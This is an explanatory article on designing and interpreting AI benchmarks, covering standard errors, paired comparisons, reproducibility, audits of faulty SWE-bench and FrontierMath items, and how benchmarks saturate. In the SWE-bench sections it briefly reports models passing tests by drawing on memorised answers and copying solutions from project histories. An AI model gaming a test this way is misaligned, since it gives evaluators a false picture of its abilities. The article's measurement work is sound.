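# Clean, short-lived evaluations and messier, robust evaluations of AI systems: precision, ageing and release pressure

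## What distinguishes a clean evaluation from a robust one?

An AI evaluation is any planned procedure that tests an AI system and reports a result. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, which has a defined set of questions or tasks, called items, and a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare systems. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). AI benchmarks now have a similar role. Companies publish scores when they launch a model, researchers track progress with them, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

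AI benchmarks become less useful as they age. Models train on text that may contain the questions, developers work towards the tests that get public attention, and problems that one generation of models cannot solve can be easy for the next. Evaluators have responded by hiding questions, replacing them, or setting longer and more realistic tasks. These remedies are expensive, make the results less precise, and often leave outsiders unable to check them.

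Suppose two teams test a company's new language model. One team uses GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. The set keeps only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses it as test material. The team can run the whole set with a free program from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The program puts every question in the same format, reads the letter the model chose and reports the share of correct answers. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test the same morning, because runs are short. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* lists runs from December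 2025 in which GPT-5.1 finished in about two minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in under five, while Gemini 3 Pro had completed 197 of the 198 questions after 70 minutes.

The other team commissions a dozen new tasks, each a day's work for a professional. In one, the model receives a dataset and has to write a publishable article about it. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, mentions that a researcher there chose this job when he tried to get AI to do his own work. The team has no answer key, so specialists read and grade what the model produces, and a different panel might grade it differently. The exercise takes weeks. But no developer could have trained the model on these tasks, and they look much more like the work that a customer would pay for.

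A clean evaluation, such as the GPQA run, has fixed, usually public items, automatic scoring and a result that others can easily repeat. A robust evaluation, such as the day-long tasks, is designed to stay informative as models change and developers optimise, by using hidden, varied, renewed or realistic tasks. "Robust" here describes the designers' aim, and whether a given design achieves it has to be tested.

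### Five separate choices

The two teams differed in everything at once, which makes the contrast vivid but somewhat misleading. "Clean" and "robust" are each a bundle of design choices that a designer can make independently.

*Public or hidden items.* When the items are public, anyone can look for mistakes in them and rerun the test. With a held-out set, the evaluator withholds the items or the answers from developers and the public. Held-out sets vary in how closely they are guarded. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles, keeps one private set that only a few trusted parties can access, and a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, which involves sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. In *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation says it requires companies to retain none of this data, but concedes that limited leakage may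 still happen.

*Fixed or renewed items.* LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions partly from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, research papers and datasets. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and the newest sixth stays private for a month. Scores from June and December therefore rest on different questions. To place them on one scale, an evaluator needs anchors, which are items or models shared by two versions of a test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, faced this problem when it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It kept most of the old tasks and re-estimated 14 models on the new suite (METR, 2026).

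Automatic scoring is much more common than human scoring. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching between the model's answer and a stored one, 17.1% used a language model as the judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Language-model judges are quick and can handle open-ended answers, but White and colleagues point out that they tend to favour their own answers and longer ones. Human scoring can also follow set criteria. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they applied to human contestants, and Epoch AI offers this as a model for future tests.

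Evaluations differ in the length of their tasks. A multiple-choice question takes a model seconds or minutes, while METR's suite includes 31 tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours or more. Longer tasks are more expensive to run, because an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) may run for a long time on each attempt, and attempts sometimes break. METR runs six attempts at every task, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one to two weeks as the typical minimum for one evaluation. Long tasks can still be unrealistic. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

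An evaluation can use one prompt format or several. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a fixed format makes results comparable, while several formats show how much a result depends on the wording. For agents, the same choice applies to the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and budget during a test. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about ten times as many problems with the best harness as with the worst, according to figures in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

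These choices combine freely, so a hidden benchmark can be precise and an open one can be messy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition on images that vendors never see, yet it reports standard error rates on the same data for every vendor, as Truong, Wang and colleagues describe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* commits the company to sharing all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025 onwards, so outsiders can recompute the ranking exactly. But the ranking is still a summary of human preferences, whose "noisy nature" *Chatbot Arena* (2024) acknowledged.

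The table places six well-known benchmarks by the five choices.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Public or hidden | Fixed or renewed | Scoring | Task length | Prompt format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | Fixed | Automatic: chosen letter | Short | One format in a standard run |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair of reported faults in open-source Python software | Public | Fixed | Automatic: software tests | Mostly under an hour for a developer | Same problem text, but harnesses differ |
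| ARC-AGI semi-private set | Abstract puzzles that the model has not met before | Hidden, but sent to model providers' servers | Fixed within a version, with a new version roughly every year | Automatic | Short puzzles; interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 | Standard procedure; two separately reported harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 |
| LiveBench | Mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following | Public, except the newest sixth | About a sixth renewed each month | Automatic: objective answers | Short | One format for each kind of task |
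| Arena | Which of two answers a user prefers | Unknown in advance; some prompts published later | Renewed with every conversation | Human votes | One conversation | As many as there are users |
| METR's time-horizon suite | How long a software task, in skilled-human time, an agent can complete | Partly hidden | Fixed between versions of the suite | Automatic, with human checks for cheating | From very short to eight hours or more | Harness chosen for each model |

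Only GPQA Diamond is clean in every column. LiveBench is clean in almost every column except renewal. METR's suite has the long tasks of a robust design and the automatic scoring of a clean one, so calling it simply "robust" hides the automatic scoring, which METR itself worries about.

### Three ways a score can mislead

Even without cheating or software bugs, a score can be too high or too low by chance. The selected questions might happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model, or the model might answer the same question differently on another attempt. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, and the next section gives the formulas. For a single pass through GPQA Diamond, Inspect Evals reports standard errors between 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

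Repeating a test removes only part of this luck. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would make the estimate more precise for the mixed third. For the others, the score depends on which tasks METR happened to include, so only adding tasks would make it more precise. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

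Score inflation, a different kind of error, is the part of a score that would vanish on new items of the same kind and difficulty. Its best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test items, answers or close variants in a model's training data. White and colleagues cite evidence from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, that models do much worse on problems published after their training data ends, and that on earlier problems their success correlates with how often the problem appears on GitHub, a public repository of code. Truong and colleagues cite a small comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. Ten problems in each group is very few, but chance is a poor explanation for a split that extreme. Running such a test a hundred times would shrink the standard error without exposing the inflation.

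The definition specifies "same kind and difficulty" because new items may simply be harder. In ARC-AGI-1 the public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones, and in ARC-AGI-3 the public demonstration set is harder, so the raw gap between the two scores would be a misleading measure of inflation in both versions. ARC Prize Foundation therefore allows for a different gap in each version before it treats a difference as suspicious.

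The remaining problem is poor validity. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a school-level word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the metric can fail to represent the phenomenon. For example, problems from a competition that bans calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on them does not predict how a model will handle large numbers, even if the score is free of luck and contamination.

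SWE-bench's scoring was automatic and repeatable, but it made models look worse than they were, which is the less familiar way for a metric to fail. Its items are real faults in published software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In one item, a repair could pass only if it produced a warning with a particular wording, which the model had no way of knowing. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original items, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified is the subset of 500 items that passed this screening.

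Clean designs mainly reduce chance error. Automatic scoring is cheap, which allows more items and more attempts, and a fixed procedure removes differences between evaluators. These features do not prevent inflation, and public, fixed items make scores easier to inflate. Robust designs mainly aim to reduce inflation and improve validity, although no single feature does both. Hidden and renewed items guard against inflation, but a secret question can be just as artificial as a published one. Long tasks and expert judges improve validity by making a test more like real work, but scores will still be inflated if the tasks leak.

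Robust evaluations usually have more chance error because each item is so expensive that there are few of them. Of METR's 31 longest tasks, only five have completion times measured on human testers, and the rest rely on estimates. When METR estimated the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half the time, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. This error comes from limited budgets more than from robust design itself. LiveBench renews its questions and still had 1,000 of them in its early updates, because its scoring is automatic and many of its questions are easy to generate.

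A benchmark may also stop being useful because it is saturated, meaning that leading models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that GPQA was clearly saturated. A near-perfect GPQA score may still be accurate and good evidence that a model can answer difficult science questions, but it will not help someone choose between the two best models.

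### What the number is for

Which of these errors matters most depends on the decision. An engineer comparing two versions of a model during training wants to detect small differences quickly, and needs the score to stay useful for only about a week. If both versions were trained on the same data, some contamination may do little harm, since it will often raise both scores by a similar amount. The same contamination could ruin a comparison between two companies' models. A firm considering an AI agent for its accounts would find a rough score on bookkeeping much more useful than a precise score on physics questions.

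Regulators are in the hardest position, because a threshold written into a rule has to keep its meaning for years while the companies under the rule have every reason to work towards it. Companies deciding whether to launch a model, by contrast, need an answer before a date that is often already set. Release pressure is the effect of launch dates, competition and publicity on what is tested, for how long, and what is reported. It affects slow evaluations most, since METR's procedure, unlike a GPQA run, can't be completed in the last afternoon before a launch. Before choosing among the designs in the table, an evaluator has to ask what decision the result will inform and how long it has to keep the same meaning.

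## How precise and repeatable are clean scores?

To compare similar models, a clean evaluation has to be precise, and its precision depends mostly on how many items it has. If a model answers a proportion s of n items correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

The formula treats the items as a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions and measures how much the score would typically change with a different sample. Because n is under the square root, an evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

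A 95% margin extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. If an evaluator drew many samples of questions from a pool and calculated this range for each one, about 95% of the ranges would include the model's score on the whole pool.

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the scores are independent, for example because each model answered its own random set of questions, this is

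√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. Suppose that on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Model A answers 182 correctly and Model B answers 176. Their scores are 91.9% and 88.9%, a gap of 3 points. The separate standard errors are 1.9 and 2.2 points, the standard error of the difference is just under 3 points, and the 95% margin is about 5.8 points. So the result is compatible with A being almost 9 points better and with B being almost 3 points better. An evaluator would need about 730 questions to bring the margin down to the size of the gap.

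### Comparing models question by question

The calculation above leaves out something the evaluator knows, which is that both models answered the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, it was easy for both, and that piece of luck mostly cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at each question in turn. Suppose the answers break down like this:

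| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 172 | 10 |
| **Model A wrong** | 4 | 12 |

On 184 questions the models were both right or both wrong, so these questions don't favour either model. All the evidence about which is better comes from the 14 questions on which they disagreed, and A won those by 10 to 4. If d is the proportion of questions on which the models disagree and g is the gap between their scores, the standard error of the gap is

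√((d − g²) / n)

Here d is 7.1% and g is 3.0%, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% margin of about 3.7 points. That is much smaller than the 5.8 points without pairing, but still larger than the gap. A coin-toss calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, and each disagreement equally likely to go either way, they would split 14 disagreements at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. With the same pattern of answers, it would take about 290 questions to reduce the margin to the size of the gap, compared with 730 without pairing.

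Pairing helps only when models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose A and B had the same totals but disagreed on 34 questions, split 20 to 14, which is about what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. The margin would then go back up to 5.8 points. Two pairs of models can therefore have identical scores but different margins. For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* concludes that a leaderboard can't, in general, give each model one error bar that works for every comparison. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the differences between pairs of models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores. When the questions are public and scoring is automatic, anyone can easily run both models and compare their answers question by question.

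Some of the remaining noise arises because each model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller recommends reducing this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In the HumanEval example, combining pairing with averaging leaves between a quarter and a half of the noise that pairing alone leaves.

But repeated answers also make it easy to claim too much precision. An evaluator who asks 198 questions five times has 990 answers, and if she uses 990 as the sample size, Model A's standard error falls from 1.9 points to 0.9. If the model gives the same answers every time, she has learned nothing new and the correct figure is still 1.9. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating all the answers to one question as a group. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard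 errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluation software to be 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, the real margins are between 1.7 and 2.5 times the published ones.

### What a second evaluator has to copy

Two evaluators can use the same benchmark and get very different scores without either making a mistake. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the problem set had changed in between. For the smaller o3-mini, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath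 results* reports that OpenAI got over 32% when it prompted the model to use a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% in its own harness.

The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists changes to both the test conditions and the problems. In November 2025 the organisation gave models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), because more and more models were running out before they could answer. It then reran a selection of recent, high-performing models, so any older score it left in place came from the smaller budget. In January 2026 it found a fault in the grader for one problem, and correcting it raised the scores of five models or model settings.

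Even the connection to a company's servers can affect a score. Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. But network failures and timeouts had interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI's procedure generally marked such problems wrong. Those eight problems are worth almost 17 percentage points, and the standard error doesn't account for the interruptions.

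Runs with matching scores can also solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ordinary web app and one through Epoch AI's harness. Each run solved six of the 48 problems (13%), but only four problems were solved in both, so together the runs solved eight.

To repeat a score, a second evaluator needs the test items, model version, prompt, harness, reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), token budget, number of runs and grader. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that ranks models, publishes most of these details for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The table shows the main rules from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1. AA-Briefcase, which appears in two rows, is a set of simulated office projects.

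| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | Named together, as in "GPT-5.5 (medium)" |
| Prompt | Published instructions, with no worked examples |
| Temperature (randomness of the answers) | 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value |
| Token budget | 16,384 output tokens for most non-reasoning models; the developer's stated maximum for reasoning models |
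| Harness | In AA-Briefcase, a published harness with up to 500 turns and no internet access |
| Number of runs | One, three or five, depending on the evaluation |
| Failed requests | Up to 30 retries, then a manual review |
| Grader | Software checks or language-model judges; in AA-Briefcase, the same judge always grades a given pass-or-fail check |

These rules make the index much easier to interpret than a score from a launch announcement. Artificial Analysis describes its conditions as identical for all models, but some of its rules use settings chosen by each model's developer, so two reasoning models may have different token limits and temperatures. This is sensible if the aim is to show each model at its best, but some of the gap between two models' scores may then come from the settings.

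Four of the nine evaluations, which together make up 45% of the index, run only once. An evaluator could repeat the whole suite on one model and calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the results, but that interval would cover only the variation between runs, not the luck of which questions are in the suite. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks. If a model solves the same half of them on every attempt, its score has a standard error of about 6 points however often it tries. The evaluation counts for 10% of the index, so this amounts to about 0.6 index points, which is enough to matter when two models are a point apart. The interval would also leave out the effect of mistakes in the questions, which stay the same on every run.

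### Who finds the mistakes?

Public items are supposed to let outsiders catch mistakes, and three audits from 2026 show how well this works. Two covered public programming benchmarks, and the third covered FrontierMath, which is almost entirely private.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, after three experts had independently screened each one. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults remained after this screening. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

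In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, such as using a function name that the description never mentioned. This was the most common fault, and the screening should have caught it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One problem described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

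The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, which is where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, and this is better read as a minimum. The selection also made the audit poor at finding tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, because models rarely fail problems with such tests.

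If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were at 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, but some of them were passing problems they should have failed, so their scores don't show that they were close to perfect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning drew on memorized information about when the software had introduced it. So besides lowering scores, the faulty tests gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers.

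OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic programming tasks. The next day a blogger published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems and begged developers not to switch. The post, which quotes analysis by Anthropic's Claude, describes many tests that barely checked the feature they were meant to test. One problem used tests copied from a period when the software had a bug, so a solution could pass only by reproducing it. A commenter later audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. He reported this to the maintainers and received no reply.

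OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. This is higher than the commenter's figure partly because OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

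By then the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and copying may also be a cause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

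FrontierMath's errors were harder for outsiders to find because only 12 of its 350 original problems were public. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, and Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, which found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives the estimated error rate at the original release as 7%. Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and a month later Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the total, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The May announcement came about 18 months after the benchmark became public knowledge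 in November 2024, a date recorded in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

The errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified took about the same time to come to light, although FrontierMath was mostly private and SWE-bench Verified was public. This weakens the argument that public items get corrected quickly. One of FrontierMath's few public problems had a wording error until January 2026, and several models lost the point for correctly answering the question as written. SWE-bench Pro is better evidence for publishing items. Because its items were public, one person with no special access was able to find serious problems and report them months before OpenAI reached the same view, though nobody was obliged to act on the report.

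Flaws in private benchmarks may also be becoming almost as easy to find as flaws in public ones. AI tools did much of the searching in the SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath audits, and OpenAI says that flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. An organisation can run the same kind of check without making its questions public, though outsiders would still have to trust it to run the check and report what it found.

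Corrections can change scores by far more than chance does. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists its score on the corrected version as 82.46%. That is a rise from about 145 of 290 problems to 235 of 285. The 90 extra problems could all be among the 123 that Epoch AI corrected in those tiers, though a change in the test settings may have contributed to the rise.

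The errors did less damage to comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose but the rankings stayed similar. The old version would therefore probably have identified the better of two models, even though it badly understated how much mathematics they could do. GPT-5.4 Pro's corrected score is 32 points higher than its original score, which had a standard error of about 3 points. Rerunning the old test under the same conditions would have produced roughly 50% every time, and that agreement would have made the wrong score look more reliable.

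## How quickly do fixed benchmarks stop telling models apart?

A benchmark can be useless for choosing between the best models even if its answers are correct and its standard error is small. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests language models, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the leader was half a question ahead of the second model and one and a half questions ahead of the third. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

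### How the gaps disappear

As models improve, more questions become easy for all of them, and only the few that remain can separate one model from another. Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes as an old one. If the old model scored 50%, the new one scores 75%, a gap of 25 points, but if the old model scored 96%, the new one scores 98%, a gap of only 2 points.

Chance error also shrinks near the top of the scale, because s(1 − s) is smaller there, but it shrinks more slowly than the gap does. On 198 questions, the 25-point gap is 5.3 times its standard error, but the 2-point gap is only 1.2 times. On GPQA Diamond, first and third place are only 0.75 points apart, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if the scores are treated as independent. Reducing the 95% margin to 0.75 points would take about 6,400 questions of the same kind. Comparing the models question by question would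 help, but two models that miss nine or ten questions each can disagree on at most 20.

Faulty questions leave even less room for scores to rise. If 10% of the items can't be passed fairly, the real ceiling is 90%, and a model can exceed it only by luck, by memorising the answers or by making the same mistakes as the answer key. Faulty tests put the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified at about 84%, for example. Evaluators seldom know where the ceiling is. The nine questions that the best model misses on GPQA Diamond may be very hard, or they may have wrong answers in the key, and evaluators can't tell which from the score.

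### Low plateaus

Scores can also bunch together far below the top. If a test is so hard that the best five models solve between 1% and 3% of it, it separates them no better than a test on which they all score 98%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but far below that level. Stagnation can come from noise, faults in the test or a weakness that all current models share.

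A new kind of model can quickly end a weakness that earlier models shared. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle sets, as an example of a low plateau that ended this way. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that no frontier model scored above about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Epoch AI describes a similar jump on GraphWalks, which tests how well models keep track of information in very long texts. Earlier models had scored below 40%, and Claude Mythos reached 80%.

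A low score is weak evidence that a benchmark will last. It shows how much current models can improve, but the next model may close that gap, so the benchmark may be useful for ranking models only briefly.

### Five lifespans

The table gives an early and a later score for five well-known benchmarks, and marks the changes that make the two scores less comparable.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Changes in between | Outcome |
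|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 95.45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, listed in September 2026) | Same questions, different evaluators | Epoch AI called GPQA clearly saturated after 30 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) | Same tasks, **different harnesses** | OpenAI stopped reporting it after 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | About 38% (around the start of 2026) | Different evaluators; **Artificial Analysis has since moved to a 1,000-question version** | Still separated the top five models after about a year |
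| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | Same version of the puzzles, different amounts of computing per puzzle | A successor, ARC-AGI-3, came out after 12 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | **Ten times the token budget from November 2025; corrected task set from June 2026** | Saturated after 14 months |

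Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Its later score in the table is inferred from Akhtar and colleagues, who report an 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models and a standard error for that gap. Using their formula, these figures imply scores of about 38% and 26%. In the newer version, HLE-Diamond, half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that Claude Fable 5.2 led on this version and GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

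FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose most dramatically, but both the problems and the test conditions changed over the same period. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives the later score as 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. About three weeks after the launch, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem.

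The corrections to Tier 4 cannot explain most of the rise in scores. Epoch AI's revision removed 7 of the 50 problems, corrected 12 and left 31 unchanged. The best model solved only two or three problems in the whole set in July 2025, while GPT-6 Astra missed about one in September 2026, so most of the improvement must have been on unchanged problems. The larger token budget may also have contributed. The 14-month lifespan is real, but the rise in scores reflects both better models and better test conditions.

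The five famous benchmarks in the table can't establish that benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster, even though GPQA Diamond lasted 30 months and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14. They also ended for different reasons. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and memorised answers, at a score that would leave plenty of room for improvement on a test without faults. FrontierMath Tier 4 ended because a model solved nearly all of its problems.

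*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) tracks 52 benchmarks and counts one as saturated once any model family reaches 80% accuracy. By this standard, 27 of the 52 were saturated, including nearly all of those released before 2025. The threshold is easy to apply, but reaching it doesn't show that a benchmark has stopped telling models apart. A large test may still separate two models that score 85% and 88%, while 80% on SWE-bench Verified was already close to the ceiling.

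Organisations that rank models now routinely replace saturated tests. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index replaced AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, three older tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The top score fell from 73 to 50 although no model had become worse, so anyone who plots the index over time has to keep its versions separate. Version 5.0.1 lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. Some replacements need harder tasks almost immediately. In November 2026, the three best models scored 79, 78 and 75 on version 0.1 of a robotics test that Artificial Analysis still called a research preview, and its staff were already adding harder tasks.

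### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues' study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out which benchmarks last. They went through 61 reports that major AI developers had published since 2022 and kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had a clear procedure and up-to-date public scores. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, its size, who wrote its questions and whether it had known faults.

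To measure saturation, the study takes the scores of the first and fifth models on a benchmark, s₁ and s₅, and divides the gap between them by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The saturation index is then

exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. In the study, values from 0.7 to 0.9 count as high saturation, and those from 0.9 upwards as very high.

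The standard error is not the ordinary one. The study uses

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had only 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with the real numbers the largest tests would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated almost automatically.

If the first model on a benchmark scores 94% and the fifth scores 90%, the saturation index depends on the number of items. With 198 items, the effective size is about 14, the standard error is 10.2 points and R is 0.39, so the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 3.8 points and R is 1.05, so the index is 0.34, which counts as moderate. The next table shows what happens if the formula treats test size differently.

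| How test size enters the formula | Index with 198 items | Index with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.99 (very high) | 0.99 (very high) |
| As the square root of n, the study's choice | 0.86 (high) | 0.34 (moderate) |
| As n, the ordinary standard error | 0.11 (low) | Below 0.001 (very low) |

The same pair of scores can therefore land almost anywhere on the scale. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on their own data. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed similar under all three settings. But replacing the study's version of the standard error with the ordinary one left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same category, and removing test size from the formula left only 23.3%. Using the third model instead of the fifth left 48.3%. Most moves were to a neighbouring category.

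In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (nearly half) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the study's settings, and the study is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

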